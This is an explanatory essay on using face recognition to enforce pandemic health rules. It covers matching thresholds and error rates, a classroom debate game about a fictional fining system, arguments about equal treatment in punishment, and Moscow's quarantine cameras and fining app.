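# Face recognition as a means of enforcing public-health rules: equal treatment, bias and civil liberties

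## How cameras would detect and fine breaches of health rules

Face recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images to identify a person or confirm their identity. Phones use it to unlock, airports to check passports, and police forces to look for wanted people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments ordered people to wear masks, keep a distance from one another, stay indoors after curfew, or remain at home after contact with an infected person, but police officers could observe only a small part of what people did. Engineers and some officials proposed using camera networks to watch for breaches, and some places tried it.

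One argument for automatic enforcement is that it treats people equally, giving everyone who breaks a rule the same chance of being caught and the same penalty, without the influence of an officer's prejudice. How far that could be true depends a good deal on what the system does at each step and which health rule it enforces.

### From the street to the fine

Suppose a woman walks through a station without a mask when the law requires one. A fixed camera or a drone films her. Software finds her face in the picture, and a second program classifies it as masked or bare. Because it is bare, a third program searches for a match in a reference database of named face images and returns a name. Another system looks up her address and sends a notice of the fine. Adam and Lauradoux (2022), in *Un jeu à débattre pour sensibiliser à l'Intelligence Artificielle*, describe much the same sequence for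 Eye'Wana, an imaginary product in a debating game for schools.

Most of this chain already exists as working code. *Rapid Face Mask Detection and Person Identification Model* (Khan, Belal and Ullah, 2021) describes a prototype with a mask classifier trained on 1,915 pictures of people with masks and 1,918 of people without. The program checks each face in a frame for a mask. When it finds a face without one, it crops the face, converts it into 512 numbers and compares those with the stored faces. It treats the closest match as the person in the frame and emails that person. The mask check took about 0.012 seconds and the identification about 0.008. The program could issue fines if the email were replaced with a penalty notice, with few other changes.

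The paper's tests measured how well the program finds faces and how fast it runs. For fines, it matters more how often the closest stored face belongs to the person in the picture. The published procedure accepts the closest face however poor the likeness, so it would identify a visitor whose photograph is not on file as someone else.

Errors at different steps affect different people. If the software misses a face, someone who broke the rule is not fined. If the classifier mistakes a flesh-coloured mask for a bare chin, someone who followed the rule is fined. If the search returns the wrong name, the fine goes to someone who may never have been in the station. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the search software in the Police National Database. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), notes that a false match in a police search does not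 directly affect the unknown person in the picture but can affect someone whose photograph is in the database.

### How software turns a face into a score

The software first detects faces by marking each region of the image that appears to contain one. It can miss a face that is turned away, blurred or partly hidden, and it can mark a patch of background by mistake. Next, it aligns each face by locating the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotating and scaling the picture so that they sit in standard positions. A neural network then converts the aligned picture into a list of numbers, which engineers call a template, an embedding or a faceprint.

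No single number in the list stands for the length of a nose or the width of a jaw. The network arrives at its own measurements through training on many labelled photographs. The method that Khan and colleagues used, ArcFace, treats each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Every person in the training set also has an arrow, and training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

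$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here $\theta_y$ is the angle between the photograph's arrow and the arrow of the person it shows, the $\theta_j$ are its angles to everyone else's arrows, and $s$ is a scaling constant. The margin $m$ makes the correct person appear further away than they are, so the loss becomes small only when photographs of one person are tightly grouped and well away from other people's.

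After training, the network can process photographs of people who were not in its training data. It produces an arrow for each of two photographs, and the similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when the arrows are nearly identical. Vendors use different scales for their scores, so the National Physical Laboratory warns against comparing thresholds between algorithms.

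A score measures likeness, which is an imperfect guide to identity. Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020) point out in their primer, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, that two pictures of one person rarely give the same faceprint, since hair, lighting, make-up and camera angle all change it. Two strangers photographed under similar conditions can have nearly identical faceprints. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match.

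### Detection, verification and two sizes of search

People use "face recognition" for several tasks that reveal very different things about the person in front of the camera.

Face detection alone does not identify people, but with a mask classifier it can count how many people wear masks or warn those who don't. *Enabling and Emerging Technologies for Social Distancing* (Nguyen, Saputra and colleagues, 2020) describes a camera at the door of a building that beeps at people without masks. In France, a decree of March 2021, which Maxwell (2021) discusses, let transport operators use cameras to count how many passengers wore masks. The cameras would identify nobody, according to L'Indipendente's *In Francia un sistema di videosorveglianza controllerà l'utilizzo della mascherina* (2021).

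Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks whether a face belongs to one expected person. A quarantine app does this when it asks for a selfie at a random hour and compares it with the reference photograph it already holds under the user's name.

Identification, or one-to-many comparison, searches a reference database for a face whose name is not known. The database may be a watchlist of people the authorities are looking for. Nguyen and colleagues propose a database of quarantined people's full-face photographs, which software would compare with images from public cameras to catch those who leave quarantine. The database may also cover most of a population. Mask fines would need a database of roughly that scope, because anyone might go without a mask. Large collections exist. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the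 Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, and a news story in the AI Incident Database also mentions searches of passport and immigration records.

Either kind of search can be live, as people pass the camera, or retrospective, on stored images. In British retrospective searches, the software returns a list of candidates, which more than one officer typically reviews. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), by the US standards institute NIST, a threshold of zero denotes investigation, where a human examiner sorts the candidates, and a threshold above zero denotes identification. A fully automatic fine would rely on identification without an examiner. An older NIST report calls this "lights-out" identification and says it requires a high threshold.

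### What moving the threshold does

Two rates describe how well an identification system works at a given threshold.

$$\text{TPIR}=\frac{\text{searches for people in the database that return the right person}}{\text{all searches for people in the database}}$$

$$\text{FPIR}=\frac{\text{searches for people not in the database that return a match}}{\text{all searches for people not in the database}}$$

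Raising the threshold lowers both the true positive identification rate and the false positive identification rate. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics* (Grother, Micheals and Phillips, 2003) treats the watchlist as the general case of face recognition because the system can both miss a listed person and flag an unlisted one.

A quarantine watchlist shows the trade. Suppose that 100 people who should be at home walk past a camera, along with 10,000 people who are free to be there. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) supplies realistic rates. Its testers ran the software on video of 401 volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff, against about 180,000 stored images. Applied to the imaginary street, the rates give these numbers:

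| Threshold | Quarantine breakers correctly flagged, of 100 | Other people wrongly flagged, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94 | 120 |
| 50 | 92 | 52 |
| 55 | 89 | 17 |
| 60 | 87 | 5 |
| 63 | 83 | 0 |

At 45, wrong alerts outnumber right ones, even though the software is wrong about barely one passer-by in a hundred. At 63, there are no wrong alerts, but 17 of the 100 quarantine breakers go unnoticed, and no other row is free of error either. The zero warrants some caution because it comes from roughly 4,000 passes by volunteers, which a city's cameras would record in minutes. The test conditions were also favourable, because the volunteers' reference photographs were taken on the same day as the video, whereas a passport photograph can be years old.

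As long as the false positive rate is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of stored images. At threshold 55, the laboratory expects one false alert in 57,000 passes with 1,800 images on file, and one in 5,700 with 18,000. With the full 180,000, it observed about one in 570. Extrapolating to a register of 18 million gives a rate of about 17%, though the proportional rule is only a rough guide at rates that high. The operator could raise the threshold to compensate, but for this software each 3.5 points only halves the false positive rate, so offsetting a hundredfold increase would take about 23 points, to a threshold of 78. Raising the threshold also lowers the true positive rate, and the laboratory's published curves stop at 70.

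Other software may do better. Policing Insight reports that the 16 algorithms leading NIST's rankings all miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find when the false positive rate is set at 0.3%. At that rate, the software would still wrongly match 30 people on the imaginary street.

If the database used for mask fines holds nearly everyone, the false positive rate covers only the few people missing from it, such as foreign visitors. For everyone else, a wrong fine happens when a stranger's photograph scores higher than the person's own. This error lowers the true positive rate just as much as a search that returns nobody, but only this error leads to a penalty notice for an innocent person. Anyone assessing such a system would need to ask separately how often it picks the wrong person.

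### Which rules need a name

Fining a person always requires identifying them. Under some health rules, the system must identify the person even to detect a breach.

A missing mask is easy to detect because it is visible in the image, and detecting it doesn't require identifying the person. Exemptions for small children or for medical reasons make it harder to decide whether that person broke the rule.

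Cameras can also be used to measure the distance between people, though this takes more work. Cristani, Del Bue and colleagues (2020) set out the steps in *The Visual Social Distancing Problem*. Software first estimates the plane of the ground, so that it can convert positions in a slanted camera image into positions on a flat map. It then detects the people. To convert distances on the map into metres, it needs something of known size, often the average height of a pedestrian, which is unreliable because people's heights vary and some people are sitting down. Finally, it measures the gaps between people and compares them with the legal minimum. Ordinary surveillance cameras are sufficient. *Single Image Human Proxemics Estimation for Visual Social Distancing* (2020) works from a single image once an operator has picked two perspective ratios by hand. *COVID-19 Monitoring System using Social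 Distancing and Face Mask Detection* (2021) combines a two-metre check with a mask classifier, and its processing steps do not include identifying people.

Two people standing close together may be breaking no rule, because they may be a couple or one may be helping the other up from the pavement. Cristani and colleagues expect that a system that ignores such context would raise enough false alarms to cancel any benefit. *Birds Eye View Social Distancing Analysis System* (2021) tries to work around this by deleting a violation when the two people have similar speeds and paths, on the assumption that they are together. But the system would then miss two friends from separate households out for a walk, which many lockdown rules forbade, and it might still flag a father whose toddler keeps running off. To judge such cases correctly, it would have to know who both people are and where they live.

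The same problem is worse for curfews and lockdowns. A camera can record that someone is outdoors at midnight, but not that she is a nurse on her way home from a shift. Her name might lead to her employer's records, but no database holds the reason for a trip to the chemist.

A camera image alone cannot show that someone is breaking quarantine. A man buying bread looks the same whether or not a health authority has ordered him to stay at home, so detecting a breach requires identifying him.

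| Rule | What the image shows | What else decides whether it is a breach | Is a name needed to find the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | A bare face | Age or medical exemption | Only to check exemptions |
| Distance | The gap between two people | Shared household, care, emergency | Often |
| Curfew | A person outdoors at a certain hour | Permit or urgent reason | To check permits |
| Lockdown | A person in a public place | Distance from home, purpose of the trip | Often, and it may not be enough |
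| Quarantine | An ordinary passer-by | Whether that person is under an order | Always |

Mask rules and quarantine orders require different system designs. To enforce a mask rule, the software needs to identify only people with bare faces and can leave everyone else anonymous, but its database has to cover almost the whole population. To enforce quarantine, the database can be short, but the software has to check every passing face against it, including those of people who have broken no rule. If a city used the same cameras for both, the mask rule would also make quarantine breakers harder to identify, because a mask covers half of the face that the software needs to match.

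## The claim that automatic fines treat everyone equally

### Eye'Wana's promise

The clearest version of the equal-treatment claim comes from an advertisement for Eye'Wana, the imaginary product in the school debating game described in *Retour d'expérience avec un jeu-débat pour sensibiliser à l'IA* (Adam and Lauradoux, 2025). In the game, a fictional company called Sowana offers the system to the council of Wafer City, a town of a million people facing an epidemic. Sowana claims that Eye'Wana guarantees equality before the law because it checks and fines everyone in the same way, without human bias. It also claims that everyone who breaks a rule would have the same probability of being fined, and that the police would have less work.

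Carole Adam and Cédric Lauradoux, researchers in Grenoble, wrote this pitch for teenagers to pick apart. Each product's card also includes a more sceptical account from a citizen. In their own voice, they write that face recognition makes mistakes despite Sowana's promises of objectivity, that it carries a high risk of discrimination, and that Eye'Wana would track people's every move. They have also become more careful about the equality claim. In 2022, they wrote that Eye'Wana met the need for equality before the law, but three years later they wrote only that Sowana offered it for that purpose. In their 2022 conference paper, *A serious game for debating about the use of Artificial Intelligence*, they also worry that such surveillance could outlast the crisis.

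Speed cameras have a similar appeal, because they measure a car's speed regardless of who is driving. But it is hard to find an official or vendor who made Sowana's promise about a real system that used face recognition to enforce health rules. The city of Nice's surveillance unit, for example, made a claim about accuracy, reporting a 100% success rate after the software identified eight volunteers in a trial at the 2019 Carnival, according to the newspaper The Connexion. A system that misses one person in four would still find all eight about one time in ten. Even a perfect score in a much larger trial would not show who gets fined, because that also depends on where the cameras are and what the rules say.

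### What the pupils made of it

L'Arbre des Connaissances, an association that researchers founded in 2004 to bring science to teenagers, publishes the game for free. Players split into five groups, each representing a part of the town drawn at random: city-centre workers and shopkeepers, pensioners, young environmentalists, technology enthusiasts with little money, or people who live outside the centre. Each group divides five points among Eye'Wana and two other Sowana products: Wana'Like, an app that recommends uncrowded places and gives out discount coupons, and Wana'Pass, a health passport that sets how often people can go out according to their medical condition. The product with the most points wins, and the council cannot reject all three.

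In October 2021, 103 pupils played the game in six sessions. Wana'Like won three and tied with Eye'Wana in a fourth. Eye'Wana and Wana'Pass won one each. The class that chose Eye'Wana outright liked it because nobody would need a smartphone and it made everyone equal before the rules. Adam and Lauradoux write that every other class fiercely rejected it as too intrusive. That must be an overstatement, since it tied for first place in one of those classes and lost by two points in another.

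Adam and Lauradoux describe four rounds of argument before that narrow defeat. At the start, the shopkeepers gave Eye'Wana three points because it would promote equality and be good for business, and the pensioners gave it four. It trailed Wana'Pass by 8 points to 10. Then the pensioners complained that Wana'Pass would keep them at home because of their age, and the out-of-town group warned that Wana'Like could manipulate its users. Both arguments persuaded groups to move points to Eye'Wana, which went ahead by 11 to 9. The environmentalists and the technology enthusiasts had given it no points because they disliked the loss of freedom and thought the fines unfair, since people on their incomes would feel them more. To stop Eye'Wana, they moved four points from Wana'Like to Wana'Pass, which won by 13 to 11.

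The out-of-town group had also noticed that there would be no cameras outside the centre. So within an hour or two, pupils with no special training had found two serious weaknesses in the claim: cameras cover only some places, and a flat fine is harder on the poor. But Adam and Lauradoux found that the pupils generally assumed the technology was infallible and so ignored the harm an error could do. Some asked about malfunctions, sometimes after prompting by the adult running the session.

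Adam and Lauradoux (2026), in *A debate game about societal impacts of AI*, report that Eye'Wana won the council in three of five sessions held in 2023, and Wana'Like won the other two. But of the 81 players who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, only 18 personally preferred Eye'Wana, while 37 preferred Wana'Like, 18 preferred Wana'Pass, and eight thought all three were bad. Adam and Lauradoux attribute the difference to role-play, since 24 of the 73 players who had a favourite belonged to a group that backed something else.

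These sessions are weak evidence about public opinion, because there were only eleven councils, the players were arguing on behalf of invented characters, and they had to pick something. The sessions are more useful as a record of which arguments occur to people. Several groups raised equality before the rules without much prompting, and it was one of their main arguments for a system that most of them did not want.

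### Five meanings of equal treatment

The pupils meant different things by fairness. In the session that Wana'Pass won, the technology enthusiasts listed "fair" among its advantages, while the pensioners attacked it as unfair. Adults also mean different things by fairness, because at least five things can be equal or unequal when a machine issues fines.

| Meaning | What has to be the same for everyone |
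|---|---|
| Equal chance of being caught | The probability that a breach leads to a fine |
| Equal accuracy | The rates at which the system misses breaches and fines people who committed none |
| Equal penalty | The fine for a given breach |
| Equal burden | How much the fine hurts |
| Fitted rules | How well the rule suits each person's circumstances |

Sowana's pitch is about the chance of being caught and the penalty, but people may easily assume it also covers accuracy and burden.

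Equal accuracy and an equal chance of being caught are easy to confuse. For someone who breaks a rule, the chance of a correctly addressed fine is a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{fine}\mid\text{breach})=c\times d\times r$$

The probability that someone who commits a breach is fined is $c \times d \times r$, where $c$ is the probability that a camera films the breach, $d$ the probability that the software then classifies it as a breach, and $r$ the probability that the search returns the right name. Suppose two districts use the same software, with $d$ at 95% and $r$ at 90% in both. If cameras film 80% of breaches in one district and 40% in the other, the chances of a fine are 68% and 34%. People who commit a breach in the first district are twice as likely to be fined, even though the software is equally accurate in both.

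A city can easily fine everyone the same amount, but making the burden equal is much harder. A fine of €100 may be a day's wages for one person and an hour's for another, which was the complaint of the low-income groups in the game. Unless everyone has roughly the same means, the city would have to charge people different amounts to make the burden equal.

Wana'Pass is the game's example of rules that fit the person. Every day it analyses the user's medical record and sensor readings such as temperature and heart rate, then awards points, with the most going to healthy people and none to infected people. Shops, restaurants and museums deduct points at the door, and riskier places deduct more. Adam and Lauradoux describe this as *équitable* (adapted to each person) rather than *égalitaire* (identical for all). Real mask rules are also adapted to the person, to a small extent, through medical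 exemptions. Wana'Pass may be better aimed at the disease, because an infected person in a restaurant is a greater danger than a healthy one. But it would keep old people at home more than others in the name of protecting them, and one of the 2021 classes rejected it for that reason. It also requires far more information about each person than a camera that looks for bare faces.

### A lottery of fines and a machine with equal errors

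Suppose officials identify all 10,000 people who broke a mask rule in one week, draw 100 of them at random and send each the same fine. Everyone who broke the rule has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of being fined, and no innocent person is fined. The lottery therefore meets both conditions of the equal-treatment claim, even though 99% of the people who broke the rule are not fined.

Many people would accept this as fair in a sense. The philosopher Tim Henning's article *From Choice to Chance?* starts with a rescuer who can save only one of two people. Many writers in ethics, economics and political science hold that the rescuer should toss a coin, so that each person gets an equal chance. Fines differ from rescues because the city could often punish more people if it tried harder. When it can't, drawing lots at least keeps prejudice out of the choice.

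A city would have little need of face recognition if its only aim were to give everyone an equal chance of being checked. Officers could stop every twentieth person who enters a station, or check the stations in a random order. They would still have some discretion about whom to let off, but much less than when they choose whom to approach, and the city would not need a database of the whole population's faces.

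Cameras could make the chance of being caught high. If the chance is one in a hundred, one person is fined and 99 others who did the same thing are not, whereas at 99 in a hundred nearly all of them are fined. Some people who ask for equal enforcement want similar outcomes as well as similar odds. Only a system that catches nearly everyone who breaks the rules can provide that, and it would have to watch nearly everyone, nearly everywhere.

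If a face recognition system wrongly fined one law-abiding passer-by in 10,000, whatever their race, sex or age, its errors would be spread evenly. But in a station with 200,000 such passers-by a day, it would still fine 20 innocent people daily. They would have been punished for nothing, even though they could not complain of discrimination.

Even if the error rate per passage is the same for everyone, people who pass more cameras are more likely to be fined wrongly. A cleaner who crosses the city for several jobs may pass ten cameras a day, while someone who works from home may pass two. If one passage in 10,000 leads to a wrong fine and the errors are independent, the cleaner has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong fine over 100 days, and the person who works from home has about a 2% chance. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on people who look like someone else in the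 database, and those people could be fined wrongly repeatedly.

Software that treats two districts exactly alike can still issue less reliable fines in one of them. Suppose each district has 1,000 people, and the system fines 90% of those who break the rule and 1% of those who keep it. In the careless district, 200 people break the rule, and the system fines 180 of them plus eight innocent people. In the careful district, only 20 people break it, and the system fines 18 of them plus about ten innocent people. About 4% of fines are wrong in the careless district and about 35% in the careful one. An appeals office that assumed every fine was equally reliable would therefore be unfair to the careful district.

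### Seven premises

To get from biased officers to the conclusion that a city should install something like Eye'Wana, a supporter needs all of the following:

1. Police officers enforce health rules unequally.
2. Cameras watch everyone alike.
3. The system applies one rule to everyone.
4. It recognises everyone equally well.
5. The same fine is the same penalty for everyone.
6. Bias does not come back in through human choices.
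7. Equal treatment is reason enough to adopt the system.

The argument depends on premise 1, because if officers already enforced the rules evenly, cameras might catch more people but could not make enforcement fairer. Whether officers did so during the pandemic is a factual question, as are most of the claims in premises 2 to 5.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 together are meant to show that everyone has an equal chance of being caught. Premise 2 concerns the probability $c$ that a camera films the breach. Premise 4 concerns both $d$ and $r$, since a mask classifier and a search can each be less accurate on some faces. Premise 3 concerns what counts as a breach. A rule can have the same wording for everyone and still be far easier for some people to keep. For example, a homeless person cannot follow an order to stay at home. A supporter who only wants the fines to be the same amount doesn't need premise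 5, but then has no answer to the low-income groups in the game.

Premise 6 is included because people still decide where to put the cameras, which rules to automate, where to set the threshold, whose photographs to load, and which fines to cancel on appeal. Adam and Lauradoux add that AI systems reproduce and amplify the human biases in the data that engineers feed them. Automation could therefore replace an officer's prejudice on the street with prejudice in an office, where a passer-by is less likely to see it.

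Premise 7 is a value judgement and could be false even if all the earlier premises were true. In the game, the adult running the session has the pupils compare the products on six points: effectiveness, individual liberty, privacy, economic and environmental cost, accessibility and discrimination, and the risk of errors or misuse. Equal treatment falls under only one of these. In the 2021 sessions, the pupils who rejected Eye'Wana mostly did so because they found it intrusive, and treating everyone equally would not make it less so. Adam and Lauradoux found that the same pupils ranked stopping the virus below every other consideration, which they thought unsurprising because people of that age often do not feel at risk. A council that took the epidemic more seriously might accept the intrusion for the sake of effectiveness, but it would then need evidence that the fines reduced infections.

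A supporter can reasonably reply that this standard is too strict. No system treats everyone exactly alike, so the cameras should be compared with the officers they would replace, and they need only treat people more equally than those officers do. This weaker claim is much more plausible, and it can hold even if premises 2 to 5 have many flaws.

How well the claim holds up depends on how one measures inequality. In an invented example, officers fine three in every 1,000 breaches by one group and one in every 1,000 by another. Cameras then replace the officers, and 520 in every 1,000 breaches by the first group lead to fines, compared with 400 in every 1,000 by the second. The first group used to be three times as likely to be fined for a breach and is now only 1.3 times as likely, which looks like a large improvement. But the gap has grown from two fines per 1,000 breaches to 120, because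 the cameras catch so many more people. Members of the first group might well feel that things have got worse.

But all 520 of those people broke the rule. If it is not unjust to fine a guilty person while others go unpunished, neither the ratio nor the gap matters much, and premise 1 loses most of its moral force.

### Does uneven enforcement wrong the guilty?

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this mainly in connection with the death penalty in the United States. Opponents pointed out that courts executed only a few of the many convicted murderers, and that race seemed to influence which ones. Ernest van den Haag, a professor of jurisprudence who supported capital punishment, thought the objection irrelevant. "Guilt is personal," he wrote in *The Ultimate Punishment* (1986). He argued that a murderer deserves punishment for what he did, and that another murderer's escape does not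 make him less guilty. Van den Haag accepted that even a lottery among the guilty, or a system that executed only guilty Black people and spared guilty white people, would punish nobody unjustly. He thought the injustice lay in letting the others off, but allowed that such discrimination would violate the American constitution.

Applied to health rules, his argument is that a woman who went without a mask and had no exemption deserves her fine, even if the officer ignored three other offenders on the same platform. By the same reasoning, if she complains, the right response is to fine the other three as well.

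This weakens the usual case for automatic fines but provides another. Van den Haag held that justice requires punishing as many guilty people as possible, and cameras could catch many more than officers do. He also thought perfect equality unattainable, since it would require arresting every offender and having the same court try them all at the same time. A follower of his could favour cameras because they catch more offenders, without caring whether they catch everyone equally. But they should care a good deal about wrong matches, because van den Haag regarded punishing the innocent as unjust by definition. He was still willing to accept some miscarriages of justice, much as people accept fatal road accidents for the sake of having lorries.

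In van den Haag's view, a guilty person has no grounds for complaint when others who are equally guilty escape. Many people find this hard to accept, and an example with a small penalty shows why. The Death Penalty Information Center, an American organisation that publishes research on capital punishment, imagines police who ticket speeding drivers in yellow cars and ignore the rest. Most people would call that unfair, although every ticketed driver was speeding and the law makes no distinction by colour. Bedau's *Justice in Punishment and Assumption of Risks* (1987) also disputes van den Haag's view.

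One way to understand the disagreement is to separate the punishment from the choice of whom to punish. The driver of the yellow car can admit that he deserves a ticket and still object to the officer's reason for picking him. Traub (2009), in *Challenging Challenges*, a dissertation written to refute van den Haag on his own terms, includes two arguments of roughly this type, about whether an authority that punishes in a discriminatory way is legitimate. Traub puts more weight on a different argument, about how the offender experiences the sentence.

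The distinction also explains why a lottery seems so much better than a racist officer, even though both may fine 100 people out of 10,000. People fined by lottery have had bad luck, but those the officer singles out for the colour of their skin are insulted as well as fined, and they can expect it to happen again.

Face recognition software that fails more often on one group's faces changes that group's chances of being fined without anyone intending it, like a lottery with badly mixed tickets. This seems fairly innocent if discrimination is wrong because of a prejudiced motive, but the lack of a motive is no excuse if the wrong is making a person's chance of punishment depend on race. The lottery comparison also gets weaker over time. A city may not know at first that its software works unevenly, but if it keeps issuing fines after seeing the test results, it has chosen to let race affect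 who is fined.

Stephen Nathanson, who opposed van den Haag on the death penalty, gives a reason not to overstate the problem of arbitrary punishment. Supporters of capital punishment had warned that if arbitrariness were enough to condemn a punishment, the state would have to abolish all punishments, because some arbitrariness exists throughout criminal justice. In *Does It Matter if the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?*, Nathanson (1985) answers that arbitrariness counts especially against the death penalty, because death is far more severe than any other punishment and executions appear unnecessary for public safety.

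On the first count, arbitrariness matters much less for a mask fine, which a city can refund if it has made a mistake. The second count is less reassuring, since some fines under health rules, such as one for sitting alone on an empty beach, do very little for anyone's safety. Nathanson's reasoning still poses a problem for premise 7. If uneven fines are only a minor wrong, evening them out is only a minor benefit, and it is difficult to see how that could justify identifying people throughout a city. The case for doing so is stronger where fines are persistently uneven by race, because the harm of being singled out repeatedly does not depend on the size of the fine.

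Van den Haag's argument also covers only the guilty, but biased enforcement affects innocent people too. This limit matters more for curfews than for murder trials. An officer who suspects Black passers-by of breaking curfew will sometimes stop a Black nurse on her way home from a shift. She has broken no rule, yet she has to account for herself while her white colleague walks past. Even if van den Haag is right about everyone who receives a deserved fine, he has given no reason to dismiss her complaint. An automatic system could spare her the encounter if it knew about her shift and did not mistake her for somebody else.

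## How face recognition was used to enforce Covid-19 rules

Moscow came closest to building something like Eye'Wana. In 2020, the city ran two separate systems. A network of cameras in public places recognised people who had left quarantine, and the police handled the penalties. A phone app automatically fined people who failed to prove that they were at home, but it covered only those the city had ordered to install it.

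### Moscow's cameras and the quarantine list

In February 2020, Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, announced on his website that officials were using the city's face recognition network to check on people in quarantine. About 2,500 people in Russia were under quarantine on 21 February, according to Meduza's *Moscow government uses new facial recognition system to enforce coronavirus quarantine*. Quarantine orders lasted two weeks and applied to anyone who might have caught the virus. People arriving in Moscow from China had to isolate wherever they were staying, even in a hotel room.

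Sobyanin illustrated the system with the story of a young Chinese woman who went into hospital soon after landing. In Meduza's version, cameras caught her breaking quarantine by meeting a friend in the hospital yard. Loguinova-Yakovleva (2020) reports in *For Moscow's quarantined, 100,000 cameras are watching* that the cameras caught her flatmate, who had gone outside and met a male friend. In both versions, officials also traced the taxi driver who had picked the woman up at the airport. Loguinova-Yakovleva adds that they collected contact details for more than 600 of the woman's neighbours. Meduza reports that Sobyanin blamed the woman's diagnosis on a laboratory error, which would mean she did not have the virus.

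Loguinova-Yakovleva puts the size of the camera network at 170,000, while INCLO's *Russia*, a summary by an international group of civil liberties organisations, puts it at 178,000. The city had connected a little over 100,000 of the cameras to face recognition software. ABC News' *How Russia is using facial recognition to police its coronavirus lockdown* reports that medics at the airport photographed arriving passengers three times while testing them, and officials added the passengers to a quarantine watchlist. The software made a temporary template of every face that passed a connected camera, compared it with the watchlist, and alerted a police command centre if it found a match. The main developer, NtechLab, said that a search took under ten seconds and largely worked on people in masks, because the software could use the area around the eyes.

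Vladimir Bykovsky, a 32-year-old employee of a patent firm, was on the list because he had flown in from South Korea in early March. After a few days without symptoms, he took out his rubbish and went back inside. Half an hour later, the police rang his bell and told him that a camera on his building's front door had spotted him. He was surprised, because he had always thought the camera was part of the intercom.

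A camera at the entrance to a block of flats has a good chance of filming a quarantine breach, because anyone leaving has to pass it. A wrong match is also easier to catch there, since a stranger who resembles Bykovsky might turn up anywhere in the metro but is unlikely to come out of Bykovsky's building. Police who compare the camera's location with the address on the quarantine order can therefore trust a match at the door much more than one from a station crowd.

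On paper, the penalties that could follow a match were far more serious than a mask fine. The police had warned people in quarantine that going out could mean five years in prison, or deportation for foreigners. On 1 April, President Putin signed a law that raised the maximum sentence to seven years in certain cases.

Moscow's police chief, Oleg Baranov, said on 18 March that the system had identified 200 people breaking quarantine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Moscow Silently Expands Surveillance of Citizens*. ABC News later gave the authorities' figure as several hundred. But Erica Marat, a political scientist at the US National Defense University, wrote in a memo for PONARS Eurasia that Moscow had accused only 90 people of violating quarantine. The police may have identified many people they never accused, or the counts may cover different periods.

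It is also unclear how often the software was wrong. NtechLab's chief executive, Alexander Minin, told Loguinova-Yakovleva that the probability of a mistake was one in 15 million, but the figure means little unless we know what he was counting. Suppose 100,000 cameras each film 1,000 faces a day and the watchlist has 2,500 people. If the software makes one mistake for every 15 million faces, the police get about seven false alerts a day. If it makes one for every 15 million comparisons, they get nearly 17,000, because it compares each passer-by with all 2,500 people on the watchlist.

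In a study that ABC News cites, NIST found that algorithms from NtechLab and another supplier, Vision Labs, could make a correct identification in a fraction of a second. But when Andrey Kaganskikh, a freelance journalist, paid a dealer on an internet forum to run a photograph of himself through the Moscow system, he received about 200 pictures of other people, many of whom looked like him. The system had reported a certainty of 67%. Only 3,000 cameras had the software at the time, so they may never have filmed him, and a live alert can use a higher threshold than a search that returns its 200 best guesses. Still, the result shows how many strangers in a large city can resemble one man. Margarita Konaev, who studied Russian military AI at Georgetown University, told ABC News that accuracy usually falls in real-world conditions and that repeating the official claims amounted to free marketing.

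Other places quickly copied the idea. The Russian human rights organisation Agora counted 12 Russian regions that used face recognition to identify people breaking quarantine, in a report summarised in Meduza's *Surveillance pandemic* (2020). One supplier told ABC News that a city with a working system could switch it to this purpose in two or three days. Switching to other purposes was presumably as easy, and the Moscow authorities later used the network against protesters.

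### Social Monitoring and its 53,000 fines

The phone app, Social Monitoring, was for people who were ill. The city introduced it in April, and a decree of 21 April required anyone with symptoms of a respiratory disease, including children, to quarantine for two weeks along with everyone they lived with. According to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2020), doctors gave patients a quarantine notice to sign, and its small print obliged them to install the app. The app tracked the phone's location and required users to take selfies at random times to show that they had not gone out and left the phone behind. Anyone who missed a request or failed to install the app automatically received a fine of 4,000 roubles, about $56.

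By 20 May, 60,000 people had installed it and the city had issued 53,000 fines. Luxmoore's *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance Network May Remain* gives the official total as 216 million roubles. That is about 4,075 roubles per fine, so nearly all of them must have been for the standard amount. Human Rights Watch says 30% of the people fined had been fined more than once, so the 53,000 fines went to at most about 41,000 people. Over a slightly longer period, the cameras had led the police to a few hundred people.

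Many of those fines were wrong. Irina Karabulatova, whose disability had kept her in bed for more than a year, saw a doctor at home about a sore throat and signed the notice. She tried several times to install the app, but couldn't, and received a fine. Marina Khublarova left her flat in an ambulance on 30 April and received two fines for that day, one for leaving and one for missing a selfie. Other users slept through requests in the middle of the night, or took the selfie only to have the app freeze.

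The head of Moscow's information technology department insisted that "no fines were issued by mistake". But Republic World's *Patients critical of Russia virus tracking app* reports that City Hall cancelled 468 fines in late May because the app had asked for the selfies at night. That was less than 1% of the total. A lawyer told the outlet that appeals succeeded mostly for show, in the most scandalous cases, and that people had to prove their innocence against data from a faulty app. The authorities had received over 2,500 complaints by the end of May, according to Inquirer Technology's *Virus-tracking app angers thousands in Moscow with fines*, or about one for every 20 fines. The number of wrongful fines could be higher or lower than the number of complaints, since guilty people also complain and many innocent people simply pay.

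The best-known errors arose because the app treated a missing selfie as proof of absence, not because it misrecognised faces. It could not distinguish a patient asleep in bed from one in a bar. A police officer at Karabulatova's door would have seen at once that she had not gone out. The test was the same for everyone and did not depend on any officer's prejudice, but it was much harder to pass for people who were feverish, in hospital or unable to use a smartphone, and a system for sick people was bound to include many of them.

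The app kept running until ten days after the user obtained a certificate of recovery. To get the certificate, the user had to travel to a clinic with the app still on, so the rules required some people to risk a fine.

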